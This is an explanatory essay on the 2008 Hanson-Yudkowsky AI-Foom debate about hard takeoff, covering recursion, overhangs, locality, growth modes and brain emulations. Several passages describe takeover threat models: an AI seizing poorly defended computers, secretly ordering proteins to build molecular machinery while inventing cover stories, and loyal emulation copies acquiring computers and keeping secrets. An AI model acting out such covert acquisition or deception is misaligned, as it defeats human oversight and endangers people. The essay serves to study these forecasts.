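# The signs of a hard takeoff that Yudkowsky and Hanson named in their 2008 debate

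## The 2008 exchange and its terms

The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom debate was an exchange of blog posts in 2008 between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist. They disagreed about what would happen once an AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky thought one AI would probably go from weak to far smarter than anything else on Earth within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected machine intelligence to speed up the whole economy, with many developers and firms sharing the gains.

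The disagreement affects what people should do before a takeoff. Yudkowsky argued that the goals of the first AI to take off would determine the future, so somebody has to get them right in advance. Hanson expected property law, insurance and competition to restrain AI developers much as they restrain people who keep dangerous dogs.

### The participants and the record

Hanson had trained in physics and philosophy and had spent nine years as a computer researcher, but in this debate he relied mostly on ideas from the study of economic growth. Yudkowsky worked on AI theory at the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias.

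Yudkowsky and Hanson opened the argument on 23 June 2008. Yudkowsky wrote that natural selection and the human brain had produced everything complex on Earth while hardly ever redesigning themselves, and that an AI able to rewrite itself would break with that history. Hanson replied the same day that the theory was untested and fitted poorly with the dates when growth had sped up. Both men were about to travel, and the main series ran from 12 November into December. It began with Hanson's post about an imaginary company that secretly improves its own tools until it can take over the world. Carl Shulman contributed two guest posts and James Miller one. Hanson and Yudkowsky both believed that rational people should not simply agree to disagree, which helps explain the length of the exchange. They did not reach agreement, and on 8 December Yudkowsky wrote that he, like Hanson, felt burned by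 the conversation and doubted that they would finish it.

MIRI later published the posts as a free e-book of more than 700 pages, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). It also contains comments by the participants, the transcript of a live debate from 2011, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report that Yudkowsky wrote in 2013. LessWrong's index page of the same name mentions a further post by Hanson from 2014.

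The e-book should be used with some care as a historical record, because MIRI made small updates and corrections. The title of Yudkowsky's June post contains "intelligence explosion", while its original web address contains "singularity". A post by Hanson from February 2010 appears among those from December 2008. Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's case, "AI Go Foom", is dated 10 November but quotes a post from 18 November.

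### How fast

People use "takeoff" for at least three questions about the arrival of powerful AI: how fast it would happen, how local it would be, and how soon it would come.

A *hard takeoff* is a rise in AI capability from below human level to far above it, too fast for society to respond. A system that struggles with a junior programmer's work in March and out-invents every laboratory in the world by April would qualify. The debaters used *FOOM* to mean a hard takeoff that an AI drives by improving itself. Yudkowsky's post "Recursive Self-Improvement" sets a high bar for FOOM, requiring that the AI be able to quickly deliver technologies that would take humans decades. He often used the two terms interchangeably, though he also described sudden jumps that require no self-redesign, such as an AI taking over thousands of poorly defended computers. He pointed out that I. J. Good had already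 suggested the basic idea, that a smart mind making itself smarter would set off an "intelligence explosion".

Yudkowsky called the process behind FOOM *recursion*, a feedback loop in which a mind's output improves the design of that same mind. His example is an AI that is asked to write a better algorithm for storing memories than the one it uses. This starts as an ordinary programming job, but the AI can then install the new algorithm in itself. Unlike a human scientist, who has the same brain after discovering how memory works, the AI would bring an improved memory to its next job, which may be another improvement.

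Hanson's forecast was fast by ordinary standards. He thought the world economy might, after a transition of a few years at most, double every week to every month. Yudkowsky gave the current doubling time as sixteen years, so this would mean growth roughly 200 to 800 times as fast as today's. Hanson did not accept that a single AI could improve at a rate such as one doubling an hour, which he called the hardest part of the story to believe.

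Any estimate of takeoff speed also depends on the point from which it is measured. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later retelling for outsiders, puts Yudkowsky's estimate at between a few hours and a few years, depending on the starting point. He expected programmers to push a weak AI along for some time, and the steepest rise to begin only once the AI could do AI research as its designers do. His view is therefore compatible with years of visible progress before that point.

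Paul Christiano, who took over the gradualist side of the argument from Hanson, offered a definition that economists could check. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it does. This definition measures only the speed of growth, not whether one company or ten thousand are responsible for it.

### How local

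Local growth stays inside one AI or one project, while many developers and firms share global growth. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to the "fast" part of his scenario and that Hanson objected to the "local" part. Hanson more or less confirmed this in his post "Wrapping Up", where he called locality the real sticking point, but just before that he also wrote that Yudkowsky's growth rate seemed much too fast and the mathematics behind it unpersuasive.

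Speed and locality can each occur without the other. A whole industry might improve very quickly with no project far ahead of the rest, and a single firm might take thirty years to corner a market. The economist who welcomed the e-book on Econlib seemed to treat the two as one prediction, agreeing conditionally with Hanson that superintelligence would arrive in a "gradual and decentralized manner".

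The speed of a takeoff affects whether it is local. Suppose a rival project is six months behind the leader. If the takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes before the rival starts. If it lasts twenty years, the rival is half a year behind for most of that time and has ample time to copy the leader's methods or hire its staff. Hanson saw this connection and wrote that the key issues came from Yudkowsky's timescale being so much shorter than the leads that teams have over each other and the time they need to react. A sufficiently fast takeoff is local almost automatically, while a slower one is local only if something prevents the gains from spreading.

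What might prevent it? Hanson framed this as a question about *architecture* and *content*. The content of a system, in his definition, is its small modular features, and the architecture is its most important and least modular features. That Paris is the capital of France is a piece of content. Whatever it is in the human brain that lets a child grasp this fact, when nobody can explain it to a chimpanzee, is architecture. (Hanson meant more by content than plain facts. He included anything that helps a mind to direct its attention well.)

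Content can pass from one system to another if the two are compatible. Hanson imagined a large community of developers who keep to common architectural standards and trade content. The whole sector would then grow very quickly, and no project could pull far ahead of the others. If progress comes mainly from rare and powerful improvements in architecture, the project that finds them has a better chance of keeping its lead. Yudkowsky added that AIs with different architectures would find it hard to trade even content, because they would form their concepts differently.

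### How soon

The date when powerful AI arrives is also a separate question from the speed of takeoff. Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, and Hanson said they agreed that progress up to 2008 did not strongly suggest it would appear in the next few decades. An AI could take a week or twenty years to go far beyond human level, whether it reached that level in 2030 or 2090. The early arrival of capable AI therefore does not support Yudkowsky's side of the takeoff dispute.

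Yudkowsky and Hanson had a lesser disagreement over which kind of machine intelligence would come first. Yudkowsky expected AI that people design directly, which the two men called hand-coded AI. Hanson expected *whole brain emulation*, a computer copy of a particular human brain, and guessed that it would take two to six decades. For example, someone could scan a good accountant's brain and run the copy on a computer. Once the computer cost less than an accountant's wages, firms could rent as many copies as they had work for. Hanson called such copies "bots" at first and later "ems". His forecast has fared badly so far. Astral Codex Ten notes that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain emulation.

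Hanson used brain emulations to show how a revolution could be fast without being local. He expected dozens of groups to try to build an emulation as soon as an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Information would leak between the groups, and he found it hard to see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead. He thought that project would make trillions of dollars but not take over the world.

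The guest posts answered this scenario. Shulman's first post, "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", points out that the first project with cheap emulations could copy its own best engineers and set them to work on better emulations. He wrote *s* for the researcher-years already spent on the design, *h* for the project's computing hardware and *e* for the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Research then accumulates at the rate

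ds/dt = h · e(s)

where *e* depends on *s* because past research makes the emulations more efficient. With fixed hardware, steady doubling requires *e* to grow exactly in proportion to *s*. If efficiency responds much more weakly than that, self-improvement slows to a crawl. If the project suddenly gets ten times the hardware, perhaps because a government hands over the country's server farms, Shulman expected an explosion of improvement.

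Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. He argued that selling emulations would make the project rich, but anyone else with money could invest in research too. Shulman replied that others' money could not buy the same thing, since only the first project would know how to turn a dollar of hardware into cheap expert labor. In his post, Miller added the political worry that the United States and China might each spend vast sums on a race for emulations and neglect safety in order to win. Hanson answered that there need not be a race. Emulation does not settle the question of locality, because Shulman had described a hard takeoff that begins with copies of human brains and stays inside one project.

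### What they agreed on

On 18 November Hanson listed seven points on which he and Yudkowsky seemed to agree. These included that machine intelligence would bring almost unprecedented impact and risk and already deserved attention, and that both emulation and direct design were feasible. They also seemed to agree that long-term historical trends were suggestive of the future, but not strongly so, and that some people should be working out how to make machine intelligence "friendly", meaning that its goals are good for humans.

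In the same post, "Setting the Stage", Hanson put numbers on the largest disagreement. He gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would change suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to put the chance at over 10%. Hanson's estimate of Yudkowsky's view may well be too low, since two weeks later Yudkowsky called a fast and local rise "likely".

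### What counts as a sign

In a comparison of two forecasts, a sign is an observation that is more likely under one than under the other. Large economic effects from AI are not a sign, because both Yudkowsky and Hanson expected them. Steady improvement in AI over many years is a sign only if it continues past the point at which Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion.

Signs also differ in strength. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of AI developers not trading ready-made parts of their systems is 60% if Yudkowsky is right and 30% if Hanson is right. Seeing no such trade then doubles the odds on Yudkowsky's view. A reader who started at 1% moves to about 2%, and one who started at 10% moves to about 18%. Both have updated correctly but still disagree widely, and it would take several independent signs, or one very strong one, to bring them close to agreement.

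Neither man published a formal checklist of signs, so what each would have counted for or against his view has to be gathered from remarks scattered through their posts, most of them without probabilities. Yudkowsky said it had never occurred to him that his view should produce quantitative predictions, and he made only loose, qualitative ones. The closest he came to a list was a post of 3 December on the paths that AI development could and could not take, and even there he wrote that one permitted path would count against him only "to some degree". Hanson was more willing to give numbers, but he also allowed for being wrong. He put the chance that his historical pattern of growth would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half, so a break in the pattern would surprise him by only one or two bits (one bit is the surprise of calling a coin toss wrongly).

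Hanson also said that scoring forecasts fairly requires a probability for each item and someone else's forecast of the same items for comparison. He was commenting on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, but he and Yudkowsky gave few probabilities in their own debate, so a verdict on it has to rest on judgments about what each view made likely.

Another difficulty is that each man spent part of the debate describing the other's position. Yudkowsky's post of 3 December includes, among the things that should not happen, a scenario in which many specialized AIs trade knowledge and skills and improve together. He presented it as his best guess at what Hanson expected and warned that he might be attacking a straw man. Hanson quoted the scenario three days later, in "Shared AI Wins", and defended the sharing in it, so the sharing can fairly count as his prediction. Other details, such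 as the claim that no single AI would be more competent than any one human, are Yudkowsky's wording.

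## Yudkowsky's case for a sudden, local takeoff and the signs he named

Yudkowsky's forecast grew out of a view about what intelligence does. In a June 2008 post, reprinted in his and Hanson's e-book, he described a mind as an *optimization process*, something that hits small targets in a very large space of possibilities. In his example, nearly every way of jumbling a car's parts gives a heap that cannot move, and a designer's power lies in finding the very rare arrangements that work. Natural selection is also an optimization process, because it finds organisms that copy themselves far better than a random assembly of the same atoms would. He admitted that the description is only approximate, since neither evolution nor people pursue consistent goals.

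Yudkowsky thought his disagreement with Hanson began because Hanson looked at populations and their use of resources, while he himself looked at where improbable designs come from.

### The protected level

Yudkowsky separated the process that does the optimizing from the things it produces. Before humans, natural selection did the optimizing, and it produced cats and butterflies. A cat is far more complicated than the process of mutation, recombination and reproduction that made it, but cats did nothing to improve that process. A few products of evolution, namely cells, DNA and sexual recombination, did change how selection worked, and biologists organize the history of life around them. Animal brains had little effect by comparison, because what a cat learns dies with it, and a beaver can build a dam but cannot work out how to build a beehive.

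Human brains can design almost anything and pass the designs on. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while natural selection needs millions of years for a complex new design. But humans have not redesigned the brain itself. Yudkowsky called the brain a *protected* level, meaning it runs in the background while its products change everything else. Writing and science improved human thinking, but he considered their effect on the brain shallow. For example, discovering Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, did not make the discoverer's brain follow it.

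A reader of the original blog post, *Optimization and the Singularity*, objected that the brain does rewrite itself. Some blind people learn to echolocate, the visual cortex can take over reading braille, and taxi drivers' hippocampi grow. The objection is fair, and it makes "protected" a matter of degree. But the difference Yudkowsky needed remains, because a taxi driver's brain changes by inherited learning rules that the driver cannot edit, and the driver's children do not inherit the larger hippocampus.

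An AI that could redesign itself completely would have no protected level of this kind. Its machine code and the laws of physics would stay fixed, but its thinking would happen at levels it could change. Yudkowsky concluded that graphs of growth over time were a poor guide to what would follow. He preferred to compare the optimization that goes into a process with the designs that come out, which makes the future pace depend on the next big invention. If it were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe the economy would start to double every seven years or so. If it were a self-improving AI that thought millions of times faster than people, he saw no reason for growth to stay at one doubling a month. He objected to any method that gave the same forecast for both inventions.

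### Five levels of optimization

In "Recursive Self-Improvement", his post of 1 December, Yudkowsky divided the work behind any solved problem into five levels. He called the boundaries partly arbitrary. When people build a bridge, the levels are:

- metacognitive: the process that built the human brain, which is natural selection
- cognitive: the work of the brain's own circuits, which people cannot observe in themselves (they know what they see, but not how the visual cortex works)
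- metaknowledge: discoveries about how to make discoveries, such as science and mathematics
- knowledge: an understanding of how gravity works, for example
- object: the particular job, in this case the bridge.

Yudkowsky thought people badly underrate the cognitive level because they can't see it. An engineer can see how a better theory of gravity leads to a better bridge, but nobody can trace a bridge back to the wiring of a hippocampus.

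In human history, some output from the lower levels fed back into the higher ones. Farming, an object-level achievement, supported more people and let some of them specialize in research. The feedback reached metaknowledge but never the brain's circuits.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI could improve the processes it uses to improve itself. At first, human programmers do this metacognitive work. If they ask the AI for a chess program, it applies its knowledge and algorithms to the job without changing itself. With recursion, as when the AI installs a better memory algorithm in itself, its object-level work becomes metacognitive work. Yudkowsky was impatient with the reply that humanity has been improving itself all along. He argued that using agriculture to support more inventors is different from rewriting one's own source code, and that people have to accept this before they can discuss whether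 the two would have similar effects. Hanson answered that almost anything new can look unprecedented or familiar, depending on the abstraction used to describe it. He noted that one channel of growth had opened up others before, and asked how similar those cases were.

Yudkowsky expected a self-improving system either to stall or to explode, since only a narrow range of returns on self-improvement, the soft-takeoff keyhole, would produce growth at a human pace. He illustrated this with simple growth equations but did not think anyone could solve such equations to describe a real AI. He thought a new AI would stall almost at once if left to improve itself, so he expected programmers to help improve it at first.

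### Other causes of sudden jumps

Yudkowsky also expected AI progress to be uneven for reasons unrelated to recursion. He gave several in his 24 November 2008 post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*.

A *cascade* occurs when one development makes another possible. Farming led to regular trade, which led to records of debts, which led to writing. Farming also produced surpluses and cities, which allowed people to spend their whole lives on one subject. Nobody had to think harder at any stage, yet from a distance the result looks like a sudden break in history.

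A *cycle* is a cascade in which the same step repeats, with the output of each round becoming the input of the next. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The average number of further splits that each split causes is called *k*, and the reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

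Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach *k* = 1 between its 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December 1942, with the 57th layer in place, his team pulled out the last control rod a little at a time, and each time the radiation rose and then leveled off. In the afternoon they pulled the rod out another twelve inches, and the radiation kept rising. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes with *k* at 1.0006. The intensity doubled every two minutes, increasing about 16,000 times in all.

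This small difference in *k* determines whether the chain reaction is expected to die out. At *k* = 0.9994, one splitting leads on average to a chain of 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,700, splittings before the chain ends. At *k* = 1.0006, the expected chain continues until something in the pile changes. Similarly, an AI would eventually stop improving if each improvement led to slightly less than one further improvement of the same size, but it would keep improving if each led to slightly more than one.

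Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact. Neutrons repeat the same step, but an AI cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so it would not grow at a smooth, calculable rate. Readers of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* found a more serious weakness. Tyrrell pointed out that Fermi had a precise model and knew in advance which layer would matter. Another reader, more sympathetic to Yudkowsky, agreed that Yudkowsky had no model that could put numbers on his prediction. These objections seem right, because the reactor shows that a smooth change in a cause can have an abrupt effect, but not whether or when AI's *k* would exceed 1.

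Yudkowsky used *insight* to mean a piece of knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. He illustrated its absence by imagining creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, later the ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on through special cases, but never general addition. He thought that AI programmers with insight into intelligence might suddenly pull ahead of those without it, so insight is a reason to expect a takeoff to be local as well as fast.

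In "Recursive Self-Improvement" Yudkowsky added two more causes. *Roughness* means that good improvements are unevenly distributed, so a researcher making a constant effort may have a long run of easy progress and then a hard stretch, or the reverse. An *overhang* is a stock of resources that an AI could suddenly start to use. He imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves so slowly that its current plans will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents computers legally. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five. Every later improvement would also run on more machines and so have a larger effect. A slowly improving AI could therefore cross from *k* below 1 to *k* above 1 without any clever new idea.

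He suspected that another overhang already existed in 2008. Processors could perform two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second. Researchers did not know how to use that speed for thinking. If they learned how, high-quality thought might speed up enormously without new hardware.

Yudkowsky presented these causes as alternatives, any one of which might be enough for a hard takeoff. His forecast could therefore still hold if several of them were wrong, but this also makes it harder to test. For example, evidence that AI developers already use nearly all the hardware they can get would weaken the argument from overhang but not the others.

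### An AI that can do AI theory

Yudkowsky's clearest milestone was an AI that can do AI theory as human researchers do it. In "Hard Takeoff", on 2 December, he explained that an AI must be able to rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook, as well as edit its own code, if it is to take over the whole process that produced it. He expected "the real FOOM" to occur at that point. He guessed that an AI would gain this ability around the time its architecture could handle roughly what humans handle, though he called this intuition untrustworthy.

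To pass Yudkowsky's textbook test, an AI would have to understand AI well enough to improve the field and, with it, the AI's own design. Compiling a good summary of what researchers already know would not be enough.

Yudkowsky also allowed for an earlier start. "Hard Takeoff" mentions that the AI might reach the threshold partway through a cascade that began at a more primitive level. In a list of his positions on 11 December, he put the start of strong self-improvement at the textbook-writing stage or "probably considerably before" it, and called that stage an upper bound. A takeoff that begins earlier is therefore consistent with what he wrote, but it would count against his view if AIs could do original AI theory and no takeoff followed.

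### What he allowed and what he ruled out

Yudkowsky thought the future too hard to predict in detail, so in his 3 December post, "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", he named three paths that his analysis allowed and three that it prohibited.

In the first path Yudkowsky considered possible, programmers with little or no real insight create a mind that is less intelligent than they are but much faster. Its improvements begin to lead to further improvements, with *k* above 1, until it is as intelligent as a very smart human. It then comes to understand intelligence, and the fastest part of the takeoff begins. Yudkowsky called this the major nightmare scenario because nobody would have given such an AI reliable goals.

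He also allowed for a smoother path, in which programmers with partial insight build a mind that performs many tasks well but cannot handle changing itself, let alone AI theory. They improve it fairly steadily, perhaps as far as average human ability. Yudkowsky had to assume that this mind already used a huge amount of hardware or gained little from more, since otherwise a hundredfold increase in hardware might set off a takeoff. He thought this path less likely and conceded that it would count partly against him.

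In the last path he allowed, programmers who understand intelligence deeply build an AI that can prove its changes to itself correct, or at least not catastrophic. The need for proof would slow the AI's progress, while the programmers' insight would speed it up. He saw no other way to reach a target as narrow as a friendly AI.

Yudkowsky then listed what should not happen:

- A haphazard, self-modifying AI improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops.
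- Programmers push a mind that does little self-modification to roughly human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then somewhat beyond, and it goes on rising smoothly without understanding its own workings or setting off an intelligence explosion.
- Many specialized AIs take off together, as in the scenario he attributed to Hanson, with the gains spread across a world economy that grows exponentially, only faster than today's.

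Yudkowsky ruled out a halt at the level of a very smart human. He argued that an AI that had improved itself that far should be improving very quickly, faster than ever before, and that human ability is not a natural ceiling.

Yudkowsky allowed for one smooth path and ruled out another, and the two look the same until the AI reaches average human ability. Steady, programmer-driven progress is therefore weak evidence against him up to that point and strong evidence well past it. Applying this test requires a way to tell when an AI has passed the human level, but on 30 November Hanson had already asked whether a single measure of "smarts" can summarize what diverse AIs can do. An AI that outdoes specialists at some tasks and fails at others that a child can manage has no clear place on Yudkowsky's scale. An AI could also understand its own design very well and still improve smoothly. The list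 does not cover this case, but it would conflict with his claim about AI theory.

Part of Yudkowsky's objection to a takeoff by specialized AIs does not depend on trade. He compared each human skill to the final product of an economy, with many production lines behind it. An economy that can make toasters can make other things too, and he thought an AI able to replace a human in biology research would have to be able to learn many other jobs. He did not consider Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, a counterexample, because it played in an inhuman, specialized way. A separate sign against his view would be AIs that match people at open-ended research in one field but cannot learn other work.

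### Weeks, hours or two years

On 1 December Yudkowsky defined "fast" as taking weeks or hours rather than years or decades. In "What Core Argument?", on 10 December, Hanson guessed that an AI that went from unimportant to able to take over the world would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings. To do so in a week, he calculated, it would have to double roughly every three hours.

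Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week did not sound right, except perhaps at the very end. He suggested "some number of years" to push the AI to the critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before it obtained nanotechnology (the ability to build machines molecule by molecule), and further growth after that. They differed partly because they used different measures. Hanson was counting the AI's total capacity to do things, something like its economic product, including the power it would gain from physical tools.

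Yudkowsky thought a week was long enough for a takeoff because computers work on a different timescale from people. A processor running at two billion steps a second performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. On 9 December he argued that a takeoff would probably need either fewer than 10¹⁵ steps or more than 10¹⁹, because that range covers only four powers of ten, while about sixty separate the shortest physically meaningful time from the age of the universe. So he expected a takeoff to last less than a week or more than a century, and he assumed that a faster AI would overtake one that needed a century.

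He called this "a pretty naive version" of the argument, and it is hard to give it much weight. It treats the length of a takeoff as a random draw from all the timescales in physics. But AI researchers, chip factories and the experiments that test new ideas all work on timescales within the range he dismissed as narrow, so an AI that has to wait for any of them will be slowed down.

On 11 December Yudkowsky wrote that a takeoff was likely to be fast by human standards "if it happens at all", but that his argument did not require it to happen in a week and would still hold if it took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that they were still discussing a local takeoff, and that keeping a project secure for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of".

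This exchange adds a condition to Yudkowsky's argument. If the takeoff lasts two years, the leading project also needs secrecy, or rivals and governments that fail to react. His answer also weakens one possible sign against his view, because seeing no takeoff is less reassuring if projects can hide their progress.

Yudkowsky warned on 3 December that nobody could count on having time to react to a takeoff, and he used nuclear chain reactions as a comparison. Fermi's pile, with a neutron multiplication factor (*k*) of 1.0006, doubled its output every two minutes because its chain reaction relied partly on neutrons that arrive after a delay. A mass of plutonium with the same *k* that does not need the delayed neutrons can double its output in a tenth of a second. He thought a slow takeoff was no longer guaranteed because computers already ran much faster than human thought.

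Hanson doubted that an AI could take over the world without attracting attention. On 2 December he said that the less manufacturing is done locally, the harder it would be for an AI to build what it needed in secret. Yudkowsky suggested that it could order custom proteins by mail from laboratories, use them to start building molecular machinery, and invent cover stories for anyone who asked. Hanson replied that this assumed a week-old machine had extraordinary knowledge, enough to turn a few proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's. He also asked whether the AI's creators could slow its growth near human level and find out what it wanted. Yudkowsky did not think testing would settle this, because the test conditions would differ too much from the AI's later situation.

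### Why the gains would stay with one AI

In a comment at the end of November, Yudkowsky described three kinds of technological landscape. If progress is smooth, no project dominates, even if nobody shares their progress. If it is steeper, a leader can pull ahead of everyone through compound growth unless it shares. If there are cliffs, or if progress is naturally hard to share, one more discovery can let a project take over the world if it chooses, even after years of honest trade. He placed nanotechnology in the steep landscape and AI among the cliffs. Hanson replied that a claim so far outside experience with other technologies needed "a damn good additional argument".

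In his post of 3 December, Yudkowsky argued that AIs would have trouble trading what they had learned. AI programmers in 2008 could obtain data, such as databases of chess games, but they could not buy learned content and plug it into a new system. Even AIs with identical code would have trouble sharing it. If two of them see an apple for the first time and each builds further ideas on what it saw, their thoughts end up in different languages. They can agree on a word for the apple, but they would need a special language to pass on the rest. Sharing between AIs with different designs would take immense work, and cheap computing makes it easier for each to learn from the raw data itself. Yudkowsky made an exception for families of similar AIs designed to share what they learn.

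Improvements to an AI's code would be even harder to trade, because a change that helps one design may be meaningless in another. A few general algorithms might be worth selling, but an AI that could understand one and fit it into its own design would already be able to do AI theory. By Yudkowsky's account, the takeoff should have begun by then. This part of his case for a local takeoff therefore depends on the ability to do AI theory being the threshold for takeoff. If AIs could do AI theory for years without a takeoff, they could trade improvements during that time.

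Yudkowsky had another reason to expect one large mind instead of many. A thousand scientists who read one another's papers are not equivalent to one scientist who has read them all and can connect their contents directly. People solve big problems in groups because they cannot enlarge a single brain, but an AI could enlarge its own.

The evidence for these barriers came from the AI field of 2008, as Yudkowsky acknowledged when he said that anyone who expected things to change would have to make that case. Hanson made it, arguing that new technologies usually start out in incompatible forms and then settle on common standards. The barriers also apply only to trade between finished AIs. They would not stop one company from copying another's whole program, or stop its engineers from reading how the program was made.

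Even if AIs did share everything, Yudkowsky expected humans to be left behind rather than benefit, though a shared takeoff would refute his prediction that a single AI would win. Nobody designed the brain for upgrades, and its neurons would still fire at most about a hundred times a second whatever the AIs discovered. Even a brain emulation would be undocumented code that is very hard to improve. He compared humans in such an economy to a country where no one can invest and no new technology can be adopted. Standard economics holds that a slow worker still has something to trade, but he argued that this fails once explaining and checking the work takes more effort than the work is worth. An AI would not spend what felt to it like a year explaining an idea to a person in return for a slow and probably wrong answer.

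## Hanson's case for growth across the economy and the signs he named

Hanson started from the history of economic growth, which he considered a safer guide to machine intelligence than a new theory of minds. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in June 2008, he divided the human past into three *growth modes*, long periods in which population or output doubles at a fairly steady rate. He thought a fourth mode might begin within a century and that many people and firms would share in it.

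### Three jumps in the growth rate

The first growth mode began when humans appeared, about two million years ago. The hunter-gatherer population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million, doubling roughly every 250,000 years. The farming population that followed doubled about every 900 years. After the Industrial Revolution, world output came to double about every 15 years. By Hanson's figures, the farming population grew some 250 times as fast as the hunter-gatherer population, and the industrial economy grows 60 times as fast as the farming economy did.

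Fire, writing and computers are not on this list because Hanson thought nearly all inventions happen within a mode and do not change its growth rate. Between 1950 and 2003 the world economy grew so steadily that he could not identify the effect of any single technology. His explanation was that a complex product has thousands of parts, so a large improvement in one part improves the whole only a little. The world economy has more interacting parts than anything else people have made, so it should improve the most smoothly.

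If the next jump resembled the last two, growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250. Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the economy would then double every week to month, but dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives a range of about three weeks to three months. His shorter times fit better with a statistical model he had built earlier.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, fitted growth curves to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. He wanted the model to allow for both abrupt and gradual changes of mode, so he combined the output of the old mode, *x*, with that of the new one, *y*, using the formula

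C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

With *a* = 1, the total is the sum of the two. With a large *a*, the total follows whichever is larger, so the new mode takes over abruptly. With *a* close to zero, the change is very gradual. The best fit gave *a* = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and *a* = 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Hanson interpreted this to mean that farming competed with hunting for the same land and labor, while farming and industry helped each other.

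| Mode | Doubling time in IEEE Spectrum | Doubling time in Hanson's model | Doublings of output in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 900 years | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 by 2000 |

The model's doubling time for industry is only 6.3 years because it treats the economy of 2000 as still partway through the change from farming to industry. Hanson applied the earlier speedups to that figure and got a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next period of growth.

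Hanson also used the number of doublings to guess when the next jump would come. Industry had already lasted more doublings than hunting or farming, so a jump seemed overdue. The growth of animal brains before humans lasted about sixteen doublings, and if industry lasted as long, the next growth mode would begin around 2075.

The forecast rests on a small sample. There are only two jumps between economies, or three if the growth of brains counts as a mode, and the rate for hunters is based on just two population estimates from before 10,000 B.C. Hanson checked the model by refitting it with data up to 1900. His preferred version predicted a 22-fold increase in output over the twentieth century, and a simpler version, which added four growth curves together, predicted a 35-fold increase. The actual increase was 37-fold. He concluded that the model's dates were less reliable than its growth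 rates.

In "Wrapping Up", on 7 December 2008, Hanson advised people to watch for world economic growth to speed up by two or three orders of magnitude over several years, sometime in the next century. The beginning would be easy to miss. In an illustration from his paper, the growth rate in 2041 is 6% higher than usual, which would turn 4% growth into about 4.2%. Within six years, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

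### Copies of ordinary workers

Hanson doubted that even radical nanotechnology could speed up a whole economy, because it would mainly cut the cost of manufacturing equipment and plant, which made up less than 10% of US output. Labor was a more likely source of faster growth, since wages made up about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

Hanson compared jobs to a landscape and machines to a rising sea. The water had so far covered low-lying jobs one by one, which had usually raised the value of the work left to people. But once machines had roughly human abilities, the water would reach a broad plateau, where a small further rise would flood a huge number of jobs at once. Firms could then make machine workers much faster than parents and schools can raise human ones. The cost of a worker would fall as quickly as the cost of computing, and the growing use of computers would make computers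 improve even faster. The argument doesn't require a machine smarter than a person or an AI that redesigns itself.

Hanson described his emulation scenario in "Emulations Go Foom" on 22 November 2008. In it, most of the competing projects fail within a decade, and the others learn from their mistakes. When one project succeeds, its first copies cost too much to be useful, so it looks for shortcuts. It easily cuts the cost by several orders of magnitude, but further savings soon become harder to find. A few insights help a lot, though most of the gain comes from many small improvements.

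Once emulations are cheap enough to sell, customers and regulators may need months or years to accept them. The first team to make a working emulation may not be the first to sell one, and the first to sell one may not be the first to make them very cheap. Success also depends on suppliers, marketing and thousands of production details. Emulations then work on better computer chips and better emulations, and the whole economy grows faster. Hanson expected growth to settle at a new steady rate, because people would find the easy improvements first. He thought the leading nation might at most dominate the world as Britain once did.

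Shulman disputed this in the comments, arguing that a project could scan a few loyal experts and make millions of copies that all started with the same aims. The copies could buy up computers in several countries, keep the project's secrets and regularly reset to saved versions of themselves to keep their loyalties from drifting. Hanson replied that a business would choose whom to scan based on sanity and earning power, and that even twins fight and ideological movements split. Shulman doubted that the project would remain a business, since any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would nationalize it. Their forecasts differ largely because Shulman imagined a state seeking control rather than the profit-seeking firms Hanson had in mind.

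### How much the first mover gains

Hanson also had a historical argument against a single winner. In *Outside View of Singularity*, a June 2008 blog post, he argued that the advantage of starting a new growth mode had shrunk with each jump. An *outside view* is a forecast from the statistics of similar past cases rather than a detailed story about the case at hand.

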